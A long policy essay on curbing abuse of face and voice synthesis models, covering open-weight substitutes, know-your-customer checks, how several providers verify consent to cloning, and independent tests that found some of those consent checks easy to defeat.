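H3 is still awkward to run at home. The Decoder's *China's MiniMax H3 is the first open model...* reports that the company did not release the part that produces 2K resolution, so home users are limited to 768p. Instructions for vLLM, a program for running AI models, describe a setup with two RTX 5090 graphics cards, or two RTX 4090s at a lower resolution (vLLM's *MiniMax H3*). Wan2.1 needs only one 4090. H3 is therefore more useful to a website operator who can rent hardware than to a teenager with a gaming computer.

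H3's licence allows commercial use only by companies with less than $20 million in revenue. A harasser will ignore that limit but a large studio has to respect it, so being refused by a hosted provider could be a bigger problem for the studio.

In speech, hosted models are still ahead of open-weight ones. Artificial Analysis' *Speech Arena Leaderboard* ranked Simba 3.2, a hosted model, first in mid-2026 with 1,229 points. The best open-weight model, Fish Audio S2 Pro, has 1,117 in another snapshot of the leaderboard. If the two snapshots are comparable, listeners should prefer Simba about 66% of the time. Listeners judge how natural each company's own stock voices sound, so the scores don't measure which model clones a particular person's voice more faithfully.

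These gaps probably matter more to film studios than to abusers. Wan was already the main tool for sexual videos on 4chan before H3 came out, even though the best hosted models looked much better at the time. Listeners in a quiet comparison notice the difference in voices only two times out of three, so a parent who gets a frightening call over a poor phone line is unlikely to notice it. For both kinds of abuse, r is probably close to 1. It may be higher for sexual images, because a home model has no filter and keeps no records that police could use.

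The difference between face and voice therefore depends mostly on s. Hardware requirements deter some people from making video at home but are much less of an obstacle for speech. H3 has 33 billion parameters, while Kokoro, one of the five highest-ranked open-weight speech models, has 82 million. Organised fraudsters would mostly switch, but whether a student faking a head teacher's voice would do so depends largely on what other hosted services allow. If every convenient website requires the teacher's recorded consent, s might be 0.2, and with r at 1 the gate in the earlier example averts 720 units of harm. If one popular website doesn't require it, s might be 0.8, and the same gate averts 180.

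Any estimate will also go out of date. The research group Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight general-purpose models have been about four months behind closed ones since January 2026. Video and speech models may not follow the same pattern, but H3 closed a large gap within months. A provider that justifies a gate on the grounds that its model is better than the free ones should redo the estimate after every major open-weight release. A gate that works because the alternatives are inconvenient should keep its value for longer, at least until someone puts a new open-weight model into a simple app.

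### Responsibility when others would do the same

The formula gives a refusal no value when s × r equals 1, and many people would reject that conclusion. A company whose servers produce a fake nude of a woman has taken part in abusing her, and it is a poor excuse that another website would have made the same picture.

Williams and colleagues compare this to a worker who works at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's owner can truthfully say that protecting him at that mine alone would not have saved him. Some courts would still hold every owner liable. Williams and colleagues suggest that similar reasoning could apply when several AI models contribute to intimate images of one person, although they don't offer a full legal analysis. They add that a company that introduces a safeguard and later weakens it to match a competitor will struggle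 to claim that the harm was unforeseeable.

The excuse is also weak when every company uses it. Suppose two hosted services each face 1,000 attempts at misuse, and almost everyone refused by one goes to the other. With s at 0.95 and r at 1, each company calculates that its own gate would avert only 45 units of harm, so neither adds one. If both added gates, the remaining substitutes would be harder to use. With s at 0.3 and r at 0.8, the two gates together would avert 1,368 units, about fifteen times the sum of the separate estimates. Kamachee and colleagues similarly call the argument that free models make safeguards pointless a pretext for a race to the bottom, and they expect large companies' early choices to influence what users and other developers regard as normal.

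Some AI companies already allow for this kind of reasoning. By October 2025, according to Williams and colleagues, at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred to marginal risk relative to competitors' models. Anthropic and OpenAI said in their frameworks that they might reduce their safeguards if another developer released a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. OpenAI promised to stay more protective than that developer, which should at least slow any competitive weakening of safeguards. The LessWrong forum post *marginal risk is bs* objects to the concept itself because of "the way it justifies unacceptable risk-taking".

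The reply is that victims care about what happens to them, not about whose server was involved. If a company refuses a request and the abuser gets the same image from another tool an hour later, the woman in it is no better off, and she may be worse off if that tool keeps no logs. A provider also can't use responsibility alone to decide when to stop adding checks. Every general-purpose voice model will occasionally help a fraudster, and a company that refused to accept any part in that would have to close.

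Each side is more convincing about a different decision. When a provider has good reason to think a request is abusive, it should refuse, whatever the abuser might do next. A voice provider shouldn't clone a stranger's voice for a customer who admits he wants to trick her mother, even if s is 1. For sexual images the law often requires refusal anyway, and the EU's ban on nudification apps depends on the provider's own safeguards, not on whether another tool would have made the same image. The formula is more useful for deciding how much inconvenience to impose on customers who have given no cause for suspicion. Whether a voice provider should make every dubbing studio wait a week for approval depends on how many abusers the delay would stop.

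## Checking who the customer is

A provider that wants to make access harder for suspicious customers than for ordinary ones must first tell them apart. Most proposals for doing so borrow the know-your-customer (KYC) check from banking, which verifies who a customer is, who controls it and what it intends to do. KYC checks began as a defence against money laundering and terrorist financing, as *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recounts.

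A bank's check has five parts. The bank identifies the customer from documents or an official register. If the customer is a company, the bank finds its beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it. It asks what the account is for, and it looks more closely at customers who seem riskier, such as firms with owners in secretive jurisdictions. It also keeps reviewing the account, because a company that was honest when it opened the account may later change owners.

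All five parts can apply to a buyer of face or voice synthesis, but the stated purpose matters more than it does in banking. A request rarely reveals fraud by itself, but the provider can compare later requests with the stated purpose. If a company says it is dubbing one film with a cast of twelve and then clones 300 voices, the provider has a reason to call the company.

### What to ask a studio, a start-up and a freelancer

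The table suggests what a provider could ask three kinds of customer who want more than the default permissions.

| Part of the check | Film studio | Start-up | Freelance artist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | Company registration, tax number, proof that the applicant may act for the company | Company registration, founders' photo ID | Photo ID, tax registration or recent invoices |
| Beneficial ownership | Parent company and main financiers | Everyone who owns 25% or more, or who controls the company in practice | The client who is paying for the work |
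| Stated purpose | Title, cast list and the shots or lines that need synthesis | A working demonstration, and a description of who the end users are | The client's contract and a description of the job |
| Closer checks | Call to the producer on an independently sourced number | Test of the start-up's own filters and consent process | Past credits, and a call to the client |
| Continued review | New check for each production | New check when the owners or the product change | Access ends with the job |

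Film studios can be hard to check because producers often set up a separate company for each film. Such a company is a few months old and has no trading history, website or permanent staff, much like a shell company set up to hide its owner. A provider that wants to serve film productions can ask for a letter from the parent studio, distributor or insurer instead of relying on the company's age.

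A genuine start-up may still give thousands of strangers access to unrestricted face and voice synthesis, so its rules for its own users matter at least as much as who its founders are.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests a similar procedure for AI chips, in which buyers declare their line of business, intended workloads and regions of deployment, and acknowledge the prohibited uses. The seller then compares the declaration with business registries, annual reports and financial statements. The paper describes this as one layer of enforcement that won't stop the most determined buyers. This check would work less well for face and voice synthesis, where many legitimate customers are too small to publish accounts.

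*Asymmetry by Design* (2025) describes a procedure for giving cybersecurity defenders access to powerful AI models. Applicants for higher levels of access explain what they want to build and name the staff who will use the model. The developer, or an outside company acting for it, then checks the organisation's legal status, its internal controls and the backgrounds of particular people. Approved staff log in with a physical security key. Naming staff would also help with face and voice synthesis, because the provider could trace a request to one person at a studio.

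### The American proposal for cloud companies

In January 2024 the US government proposed a KYC rule for companies that rent out computing infrastructure. The Department of Commerce's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) explains that foreign hackers use American servers and quickly move to new ones after an attack. The rule would require each cloud company to write its own programme for identifying customers. The company would have to collect at least every customer's name, address, source of payment, email address, telephone number and the IP addresses used to access the account.

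Cloud companies would have to verify this information only for foreign customers. For a business customer, cloud companies would also have to identify anyone who owned at least 25% of the business or exercised substantial control over it. A new owner would go through the same procedure, and foreign resellers would have to check their own customers. The Department of Commerce left out national identification numbers because it considered them unnecessary and burdensome to verify.

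The minimum list establishes who is paying but not what the customer plans to do. The proposal deals with purpose separately and narrowly, by requiring a report when a foreign customer trains a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks.

The rule would probably not cover most synthesis APIs either. It applies to services on which customers can run software they choose, whereas a voice API only returns speech from the provider's model. The rule would cover a company that rents a graphics processor to someone who wants to run Wan or another open-weight model. Such companies might therefore identify some of the people who leave a hosted provider after a refusal, but not those who are American or have a good graphics card at home.

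When the Commerce Department first asked for comments in 2021, some respondents said that capable attackers would evade identity checks. *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements* (Slack, Duffy and colleagues) compared the proposed duties to those in finance and called them potentially burdensome. The trade association i2Coalition (2024) warned of "fatal flaws" and of harm to users who value data privacy.

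AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists the *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* as proposed but not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. A brief search found neither a final version nor a formal withdrawal, so the US apparently still has no equivalent of China's real-name rule.

### What providers check now

OpenAI began verifying organisations in April 2025 as a condition of access to its more advanced models, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025). It now runs two checks, and a product may require either or both. According to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, the business check can cover the organisation's legal name, address, registration number, official documents and intended use, and the applicant's authority to act for it. OpenAI may compare these details with official records and screen the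 organisation for risk.

OpenAI's identity check requires a physical government ID and sometimes a selfie. Each person can verify only one account or organisation, which should make it harder for a banned user to return through a new company. The published requirements don't mention beneficial owners, so an abuser could try to find somebody with a clean record to apply in their place.

Passing these checks does not automatically give a customer access to voice cloning. OpenAI limits voices made from recordings to "eligible customers", who have to go through its sales team, and it does not publish the criteria. Any API customer can create a voice from a written description, such as "a warm adult voice with a mid-range pitch". This distinction is sensible because such a description is of little use for impersonating a particular person.

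Microsoft has the strictest published scheme for voices. Its Limited Access policy requires customers to register for professional custom voices and talking avatars. Only "managed" customers, who work directly with Microsoft's account teams, are eligible. Applicants choose a use from a list, and approval covers only that use. Microsoft rejects forms sent from personal email addresses and says it normally replies within 5 to 10 business days. It may later ask customers to verify their information again.

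Personal voice, the feature that clones a voice from a short sample, was limited to narrow uses from the start. *Azure AI Speech launches Personal Voice in preview* (QinyingLiao, 2023) listed two. A customer could build the voice into an app, such as a game, that controlled what the voice said and did not let users share the output. A customer could also dub films, television and other entertainment if it kept sole control of the voices and their output. A website where anyone can type a script and download the result fits neither use, even if its owners are reputable.

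The weak point is the requirement to be a managed customer. This status shows that a company has a commercial relationship with Microsoft, but outsiders can't tell what the account team verified. Microsoft does not accept requests to become a managed customer, although others may fill in the form and wait to hear of any way to become eligible. In *Custom Avatar*, Amrutha M (2026) asked Microsoft's support forum why an application had gone unanswered. One moderator said that approval typically took one to two weeks or longer, and another added that the feature was for managed customers only, which a freelancer could easily learn too late to meet a deadline.

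Other identity systems only establish which account made a request. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares Amazon's cloud service, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on customer verification, which it defines as account identity and request tracing, "not full regulatory KYC". Amazon's tools can show which login sent a request and when. This is very useful in an investigation, but it doesn't establish that the company named on the account makes films.

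### Payment by invoice as a sign of trust

Google has used billing arrangements to help decide which customers can switch off automatic blocking in some of its text models. *Issue with LLM-specific metrics in Google Cloud Vertex AI Evaluation Framework* quotes an error message that listed two ways to get access to this setting, called BLOCK_NONE. Customers could ask Google's account team to add them to an approved list, or they could switch to monthly invoiced billing.

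A business qualifies for invoices from Google Cloud only if it has been registered for at least a year and expects to spend at least $40,000 a year, among other conditions. These conditions give some indication of the customer's age and budget, but the published ones don't cover why it wants the filter off. In *Gemini 1.5 Pro API blocking prompt help*, a developer who wanted the setting was baffled to learn of the $40,000 threshold.

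The filter rule now matters much less for text. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* still describes BLOCK_NONE as restricted, but a separate setting that turns off the configurable filters is now the default for Gemini 2.5 Flash and later models. Filters for child sexual abuse material stay on regardless. None of this shows that paying by invoice ever gave a customer access to face synthesis.

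Billing also affected monitoring. Rules that Google Cloud published in 2025 exempted customers who paid by invoice from having their prompts logged to detect abuse. By November 2026, the exemption depended on the contract instead. Google Cloud runs automated classifiers and may store suspicious prompts for up to 90 days for staff to review, but customers who have signed a Master Agreement are exempt from this logging by default. For some outside models that it classes as "Advanced AI", the company generally logs every prompt and response.

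The exemption makes commercial sense. A large studio doesn't want strangers reading the script of an unreleased film, and it has more to lose from a scandal than an anonymous user. But a synthesis provider that copied the exemption would know the least about the customers with the widest permissions. It would be safer if the provider let the studio keep its material confidential but still recorded who used which face or voice, and when.

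### Why most refusals can be wrong

Abusers are probably a small minority of the people who apply for access to a business API, so even a fairly accurate check can refuse more honest applicants than abusers. Suppose 10,000 people apply and 100 of them are abusers. A check that stops 80% of the abusers and wrongly refuses 3% of everyone else would block 80 abusers and admit 20, but it would also refuse 297 of the 9,900 honest applicants. Only about one in five of the 377 refusals would be correct.

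The check still reduces the share of abusers, from one in 100 applicants to about one in 480 of those admitted. But it refuses nearly four honest applicants for every abuser it blocks. If each of those honest applicants loses $2,000, as in the earlier cost example, the loss is about $7,400 per abuser blocked. The figure would be higher if it left out blocked abusers who succeed with another tool. Whether this is too much depends on how many people one abuser would have harmed.

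The next table changes one assumption at a time. All the numbers are invented.

| Assumption changed | Abusers refused | Honest applicants refused | Share of refusals that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 297 | 21% |
| The check stops every abuser | 100 | 297 | 25% |
| It wrongly refuses 1% instead of 3% | 80 | 99 | 45% |
| It covers only 2,000 applicants who want risky permissions, including 80 abusers | 64 | 58 | 52% |
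| A person reviews every refusal, and readmits 80% of the honest applicants and 10% of the abusers | 72 | 59 | 55% |
| Only 0.1% of applicants are abusers | 8 | 300 | 3% |

Catching more abusers hardly improves the ratio, because there are so few of them. Misjudging fewer honest people helps much more. So does checking only customers who ask for something risky, such as cloning a voice from a recording, since abusers should be more common among them. In the row for this narrower check, 20 abusers are never checked, but they get only the default permissions.

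Human review is practical because staff would have to look at 377 cases instead of 10,000. Providers differ on whether they allow it. OpenAI says nobody can manually override a verification result, although some applicants may be able to retry or appeal. In *Identity verification on Claude*, Anthropic says people who have used up their attempts can contact the company, which can look at the records.

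A provider shouldn't maximise the ratio for its own sake. It could get close to 100% by refusing only applicants who admit that they want to hurt somebody, but nearly every abuser would then get in. It also has to find out its real error rates, which no provider appears to publish. It could estimate how many refusals are wrongful by thoroughly investigating a random sample of them. The abusers it admits are harder to count because it learns only about those it later catches.

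### How a check fails

**Shell companies.** Registering a company is cheap in many countries, and an entry in the register shows only that the company exists. Some operators of nudification websites already run several brands, so they could easily produce several applicants. Ownership rules only partly solve this. If five partners each own 20% of a company, none reaches the 25% threshold in the American proposal, and the provider has to work out who has "substantial control". The Department of Commerce has asked the public to comment on what that term means.

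The company's later behaviour may reveal more. Supposedly unrelated customers may share a payment card, telephone number or range of internet addresses. An animation studio with two employees may upload thousands of different faces a week, each only once. A production company that exists for only one film, by contrast, should upload the same few faces repeatedly for months.

A genuine institution can have an abusive employee, like the school athletic director who faked his principal's voice. If the school had applied for a voice-cloning account, a check of its registration, address and leadership would have found nothing wrong. In a film company, this kind of abuse might show up as a face that isn't on the cast list or as work outside the production's schedule. The provider can spot it only if each employee has a separate login and somebody reviews the records. When a whole studio shares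 one API key, the provider can't identify the person responsible even with a good log, and would struggle to tell an employee from an outsider with a stolen key.

An identity check doesn't reveal what a customer intends to do. A teenager who wants a nude picture of a classmate and a man who wants to frighten his former wife may both have valid passports, and the check would admit them. It can still prevent some abuse, because a person who has just photographed their passport knows that the police could find them. It also makes a ban harder to evade. Both benefits depend on the provider noticing the abuse and keeping enough information to connect it with the customer. According to *Beyond Training*, OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default and lets some customers opt for no retention. If a victim complains after six weeks, the provider may know who the customer is but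 be unable to confirm what they made.

An abuser can lie about their purpose, but they have to invent a project that matches their documents and later requests, which takes more effort than ticking a box. Even an honest customer with a lawful project may still lack the consent of the person depicted, so consent requires a separate check.

### Privacy and exclusion

Identity checks create a collection of passports, selfies and business records that criminals would like to steal. A leak would be especially embarrassing for a synthesis provider, because a clear photograph of a face can be used to make a deepfake. When Anthropic introduced ID checks for some uses of its chatbot Claude in 2026, TechRadar reported that some users feared the company would store their data and use it for other purposes.

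Anthropic tries to limit the risk by leaving the images with Persona, the company that runs the checks. Anthropic's staff can view them when necessary, for example during an appeal, but don't copy them to its own systems. Anthropic says it doesn't train models on the data and restricts what its partners may do with it. However, this arrangement leaves many people's documents with Persona. A provider can reduce the remaining risk by keeping only the result of the check once the period for appeals has passed, unless the law requires it to keep more.

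Some honest customers have reasons not to give their legal names. An adult performer may work under a stage name to keep a stalker away, and a satirist may live under a government that jails satirists. A provider could let an agent, union or publisher vouch for these customers. The provider would then know whom to contact after a complaint without keeping a copy of the customer's passport itself.

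Other customers are willing to identify themselves but don't have the required documents or can't get them accepted. OpenAI accepts physical IDs from supported countries and rejects expired documents, scans and digital ID cards. This shuts out people whose country isn't on the list and refugees whose papers have expired or been lost. In *Requesting Staff Assistance*, a solo developer reports that the system rejected a Taiwanese identity card because the card was in Chinese and the account name was in English. The developer had a passport with the matching English name but couldn't try again. The post is only the developer's account, but the fault it describes would affect many honest people from Taiwan without singling out abusers.

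Small businesses face a different barrier, because some providers reserve their application channels for larger customers. *Allowlist Request* came from a user who wanted permission to generate people with Veo, Google's video model, but couldn't buy the support plan needed to ask because the project didn't belong to an organisation account. Microsoft's email rule similarly blocks a visual effects artist who works from a personal address. Neither obstacle has much to do with the risk of abuse. A fraudster can buy a domain name and a matching email address in a few minutes.

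An overall refusal rate can hide these exclusions. If a check refuses 3% of honest applicants but 30% of those from one country, the average will still look acceptable when few people apply from there. A provider can find the problem by comparing failure rates across countries, document types and business sizes, and by counting the people who start the process but never finish. It can then offer the affected applicants another way to qualify, such as a video call, a reference from an established client or a small project with tight limits. This takes far less staff time than investigating every applicant.

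## Checking that the person depicted has agreed

A provider needs to check consent as well as identity, because a well-known film studio can pass every identity check and still upload the voice of an actor who turned the part down. The studio's lawyers may have misread an old contract, or an employee may want to embarrass the actor.

Providers rely on three main kinds of proof.

| Proof | What the provider receives | What it still doesn't know |
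|---|---|---|
| Ticked box | The customer's claim to have permission | Whether the claim is true |
| Recorded statement | A recording of someone reading a fixed sentence, sometimes compared with the voice sample | When the person said it, and for which project |
| Live challenge matched to the sample | A recording of a new phrase, made within a short time and compared with the sample | Whether the person understood what the customer will do with the clone |

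A ticked box reminds honest customers to ask for permission and gives the provider grounds to close the account if the claim was false, but an abuser can tick it with one click. A recorded statement is harder to get from an unwilling person, especially if it must include a phrase the provider has only just issued, because old interviews and voicemails are unlikely to contain it. Hugging Face's *Voice Cloning with Consent* (2025) comes with example code for a "voice consent gate", so a small company doesn't have to design one from scratch.

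### How five voice providers check consent

OpenAI lets eligible customers clone a voice from two recordings. In the first, the speaker reads a fixed consent phrase, which OpenAI publishes in 16 languages. The upload fails if the speaker departs from the script. The second is a sample of up to 60 seconds for the model to imitate, and OpenAI rejects it if the speaker doesn't match the one in the consent recording. One consent recording can support several voices from the same actor. Each organisation can have at most 20 voices made from recordings, which is enough for the main cast of a film but would hinder someone trying to clone strangers in bulk.

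In the English phrase, speakers state that they own the voice and consent to OpenAI using it to create a synthetic voice. The phrase doesn't name the customer or the production. The record would therefore be the same whether an actor had agreed to one repaired line or a whole series.

In the statement for Microsoft's personal voice feature, speakers give their own name and the name of the company that will use the recordings. The customer also enters both names and can't change them later, so a statement made for one studio can't easily be used by another. In the English text, speakers say they are "aware" of the use, which is weaker than saying they agree to it, so a careful studio would want its contract to say that they agree. Like OpenAI, Microsoft accepts a file recorded earlier, so neither procedure shows that the speaker was present when the customer created the voice.

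ElevenLabs sells two kinds of voice clone, with different checks for each. For an instant clone, it recommends one to two minutes of audio, though ten seconds is enough. The customer only has to confirm that they have the right and the consent to clone the voice. A professional clone takes 30 to 180 minutes of audio and several hours of fine-tuning. The speaker also records short samples, which ElevenLabs compares with the uploaded audio. According to an older ElevenLabs post, the speaker had ten seconds to read a prompt aloud, and after five failed attempts had to ask staff for a manual check.

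ElevenLabs applies its stronger check to professional voice clones, which are the least useful kind to most fraudsters. Few people have the half hour of clean audio needed to clone a private individual's voice this way, and an instant clone is good enough for a phone call. The professional check matters more for famous actors, because anyone can find hours of their speech. ElevenLabs also blocks the voices of hundreds of public figures, according to Biometric Update.

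xAI has published two accounts of its voice cloning that are hard to reconcile. In its announcement, xAI's *Custom Voices*, the company describes a two-stage check for every voice. The speaker reads a passphrase, which software transcribes as they speak, and then the software compares that clip with the full recording. xAI adds that customers can't clone a voice from an existing recording. But in the developer documentation, xAI's *Custom Voices*, last updated in October 2026, customers with an Enterprise contract can create a voice through the API by uploading a clip of up to 120 seconds. The clip is the only required field, and there is no field for a passphrase or any other proof of consent. xAI may check these customers by contract or in some other way, but it doesn't describe one.

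The announcement also suggests the product for people who have lost the ability to speak. If the live check applied to everyone, the product would help only those who recorded themselves before losing their speech. Someone whose voice exists only in family videos would need another way to prove consent.

Speechify has the most demanding published procedure of the five. Until September 2026, an API customer who wanted to clone a voice only had to supply the speaker's name and email address. According to Speechify's *Migrating to verified voice-cloning consent*, the customer now requests a phrase when the speaker is ready to record, and the speaker reads it aloud. The phrase expires soon and can be used only once, by that customer. Speechify transcribes the recording, compares it with the phrase and the voice sample, and keeps it as evidence. Speechify's *Voice cloning consent* says the company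 doesn't accept permission relayed by someone else.

Speechify switched off the old method for all customers on 23 September, without its usual 12 months' notice, because it considered unverified cloning "a safety liability". Voices that customers had cloned before then still work, including any whose only evidence of consent is a name and an email address. A provider that makes its check stricter could instead give customers a few months to verify their old voices, then disable any that remain unverified.

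### Seedance 2.0 and the return of real faces

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, introduced its consent check for faces after a public scare. In February 2026 it opened its video model Seedance 2.0 for testing on Jimeng, its Chinese video app. Two days later Pan Tianhong, who founded the media outlet MediaStorm, posted a video showing what the model could do with one photograph of him. The model had recreated his voice, his office and a view of him from behind, according to Sixth Tone's *Viral Deepfake Demo Prompts ByteDance to Limit New AI Video Tool*. TechNode reports that the voice was nearly identical to his own, although he had supplied no recording.

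The model had probably learned Pan's voice and the layout of the office from his videos during training, since he is a popular video creator and a photograph of a face contains neither. If so, it couldn't do the same to a private person. But the demonstration showed a gap in the checks described above, which all begin when a customer uploads a voice recording and so miss a voice generated without one. A provider whose model generates sound and pictures together also has to consider the voice it produces. The provider could, for example, give every real face a stock voice until the person has agreed to the use of their own.

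Jimeng's operators announced the same day that they would no longer accept photos or videos of realistic people as references. Jimeng and Doubao, another ByteDance app, also began requiring users to record their own face and voice live before creating a digital avatar.

These limits came too late to avoid a dispute with Hollywood. A clip of Tom Cruise fighting Brad Pitt on a rooftop went viral, and Disney and Paramount Skydance sent cease-and-desist letters. Disney's letter accused ByteDance of treating Disney characters as free clip art, according to Ars Technica's *ByteDance backpedals after Seedance 2.0 turned Hollywood icons into AI “clip art”* (2026). ByteDance promised safeguards for characters and celebrities. The Next Web's *ByteDance adds watermarking and IP guardrails to Seedance 2.0* (2026) reports that six major studios had sent letters by the end of March. The letters Ars Technica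 describes concerned copyright in characters such as Spider-Man and Darth Vader, while the objection to the use of actors' likenesses came from their union, SAG-AFTRA.

ByteDance then released the model through its editing app CapCut to paying users in seven countries, excluding the United States and India. This version blocked every image or video that contained a real face. A ban like that removes the need to check consent, but it also stops a film studio from using its actors' faces when they have all agreed.

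Customers can now use real faces again if the person depicted passes a liveness check, which tests that a live person is in front of the camera. ComfyUI, which makes software for running image and video models, describes the steps for its users. The customer uploads a portrait and receives a link. Someone opens the link on a phone or in a browser and completes the check, which takes less than 30 seconds. ByteDance then issues one code for the verified person and another for the picture. To add another picture of the same person, the customer enters the person's code, and ByteDance compares the face with the original verification. If it matches, nobody has to repeat the live check. Portraits of invented people need no check, so the scheme also depends on ByteDance correctly recognising which portraits are real.

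This arrangement suits film work because one person's permission covers any number of pictures of them. However, the check only shows that the person once looked into a camera. ComfyUI's instructions don't mention an expiry date, a description of the project or a way for the person to withdraw. The customer keeps the code, and an actor who verified her face for one commercial has no obvious way to stop its use in the next. Other companies that sell Seedance may add their own conditions.

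### Sora's likeness feature

OpenAI's video app Sora gave the person depicted much more control. When it launched in September 2025, users could create a "cameo" by recording a short video and responding to audio challenges. According to VentureBeat, they decided whether only they, selected contacts, mutual contacts or everyone could use it. OpenAI explained in *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025) that users could see every video that included their likeness, even other people's unpublished drafts, and could delete videos or revoke access at any time. Axios' *OpenAI's Sora app lets friends swap AI video cameos* (2025) notes that uploaded photos could not contain people, which left the cameo as the approved way to put a friend in a video.

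Some users still regretted taking part. People who had shared their likenesses saw videos of themselves shouting racial slurs or appearing in material for fetish accounts, according to *Sora is showing us how broken deepfake detection is*. The check had correctly confirmed that they had opted in, but they had agreed to appear in their friends' videos without seeing a script. OpenAI later let users turn on stricter limits on embarrassing situations and major changes to their appearance. A studio contract avoids some of these problems by describing the scenes in advance.

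By March 2026 OpenAI had renamed cameos "characters", following a lawsuit by the company Cameo that iAfrica mentions. On 23 March it also began to accept photographs of real people if the user attested that those people had consented, according to OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026). An attestation is weaker proof than the verification used for characters, and OpenAI compensated by applying stricter content limits to videos made from photographs. Other providers could sensibly also allow less when they have weaker proof of consent.

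There was almost no time to see how well this worked. A day later, Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported the planned closure and pointed to the large amount of computing power Sora used. The app closed on 26 April, and OpenAI set 24 September as the end date for the API. In *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*, OpenAI also promised to permanently delete users' data after any final export period.

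Sora may return as a tool for film-makers. The Information reported the plan in October in *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora*. According to 杨's (2026) summary of that report, *消息称 OpenAI 计划“复活”Sora*, OpenAI was in talks with a start-up co-founded by the producer Jeffrey Katzenberg and Sora's former research head, Bill Peebles, but the two sides had not agreed terms. If the deal goes ahead, the new company should ask everyone for consent again, because people who scanned their faces to joke with friends did not agree to appear in commercial film software.

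### What independent tests found

Outside testers have found weaknesses in several providers' consent checks. The best-known test is *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, published in March 2025 by Consumer Reports, an American non-profit organisation that evaluates products. The researchers chose six free or cheap products with a range of safeguards and tried to clone an employee's voice from publicly available audio. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Brookman (2025) told the US Senate that they succeeded easily with ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo, which required only a ticked box or a similar declaration.

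Descript and Resemble AI required the customer to speak a particular phrase. But NBC Miami reports that the researchers easily got around Resemble AI's check too, and that Descript's was the only one that was somewhat effective. By that account, five of the six products failed to protect the employee, one more than Brookman's count suggests.

Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning* points out that the study was small, relied partly on companies' self-reports and did not get a response from every company. The study also tested whether a determined researcher could clone a colleague's voice, so it can't show how many casual abusers would give up when asked to read a phrase. ElevenLabs replied that it already screened customers, blocked public figures and used a spoken challenge, but these measures did not stop the researchers from cloning an ordinary employee's voice.

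*Draft Complaint* (2026), which UCLA law students prepared for Consumer Federation of America, reports a newer test of Speechify. It is dated 27 July and addressed to the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general. The students opened free and paid accounts on Speechify's consumer product and on Speechify Studio, its product for creators. They cloned the voices of one private person and one public figure who had not licensed his voice. Speechify showed them a script to read aloud and a box to tick, but neither prevented an unauthorised clone. The cloned voices read out every scam script the students tried, including a grandchild's plea for bail money. The students also had a clone of Joe Biden's voice repeat the message from the New Hampshire robocalls.

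The complaint is advocacy, and its first pages don't give the number of attempts. But a single success is enough to prove that a customer could clone someone without permission.

Speechify introduced its live challenge seven weeks after the date on the complaint, but the timing doesn't show that the complaint prompted it. The students tested the consumer and Studio products, whereas the challenge applies to the API. Consumer Reports had also criticised Speechify more than a year earlier. Speechify's instructions for the challenge deal only with the API, so anyone relying on it would need to confirm whether it also covers Studio.

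Live checks for faces have failed too. Reality Defender, which sells deepfake detection, got past Sora's likeness check within 24 hours of its release, impersonating every executive and entertainer it tried. *OpenAI’s Sora Underscores the Growing Threat of Deepfakes* (Ostrovsky, 2025) quotes the company's chief executive as saying that "any smart 10th grader" could work out the tools. OpenAI replied that the researchers had built a sophisticated system and that it was continually strengthening its defences. Reality Defender has a commercial interest in making deepfakes look hard to stop, but OpenAI did not dispute the result.

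No one appears to have published a test of Speechify's new challenge, OpenAI's or Microsoft's voice checks, or ByteDance's face verification, so a provider shouldn't assume that its own check works just because it resembles a competitor's. It can hire outside testers to try to defeat the check by impersonating people who have consented, and repeat the tests as synthesis tools improve.

The testers should also look for ways to avoid the check. ElevenLabs has a strong check for one kind of clone but requires only a ticked box for the other. xAI describes a live check in its announcement but lists no equivalent for its Enterprise API. An abuser will take the easier route, so the weaker check determines how much protection the person depicted gets.

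### Performers who cannot take a live check

Film productions often can't put the person depicted in front of a camera or microphone at the right moment. Under ComfyUI's post, a commenter who claims to be a visual effects producer called the Seedance procedure "completely impractical" for professional work and argued that an actor's written consent for a specific project should be enough. A production may need pictures of the same actor at different ages, with and without make-up, and can't call the actor back each time. The actor might also refuse to give face data to a company they have no relationship with.

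This objection is partly mistaken, because the liveness check runs on a phone, so an actor shouldn't have to travel to the studio, and later pictures only have to match the first. But the comparison could well fail when the actor is 60 and the reference pictures come from a film they made at 25, or when make-up covers half the face. The concern about biometric data is also reasonable, especially since an actor may have no contract with the provider that holds it.

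For voices, ElevenLabs offers a good alternative when an actor can't attend. The actor makes and verifies a professional clone on a personal account, then shares it with the studio through a private link. ElevenLabs' *How do I share a voice?* explains that the actor can restrict the link to particular email addresses. *Can I create a Professional Voice Clone of someone else's voice?* states that the studio can't create the clone itself, even with the actor's consent. The actor can do all this at home, weeks before the production needs the voice, and keeps control of the clone.

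A provider cannot use a live check to confirm that a dead performer agreed to be depicted. Sora's users made videos of Martin Luther King Jr. and Michael Jackson, even though OpenAI said it took measures to block public figures. A provider that wants to permit depictions of dead performers should ask for a licence covering the particular production, and for a will, court document or similar evidence that the signer controls the rights. If several heirs share control, one signature may not be enough. The provider should also ask whether the performer left any instructions, because an estate that needs money may agree to something the performer had refused. Where heirs have no legal rights, the provider can still require the family's agreement as its own policy.

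Children can pass a live check, but they can't give valid consent alone. A parent or guardian has to sign, and the provider has to verify both the adult's authority and the child's identity. Checking the parent's own face or voice doesn't verify the child's. Asking the child is also worthwhile, since a parent who receives the fee has a conflict of interest. Permission should be short-term and limited to one production, because a growing child's face and voice soon stop matching the reference and because the child should get to decide again as an adult.

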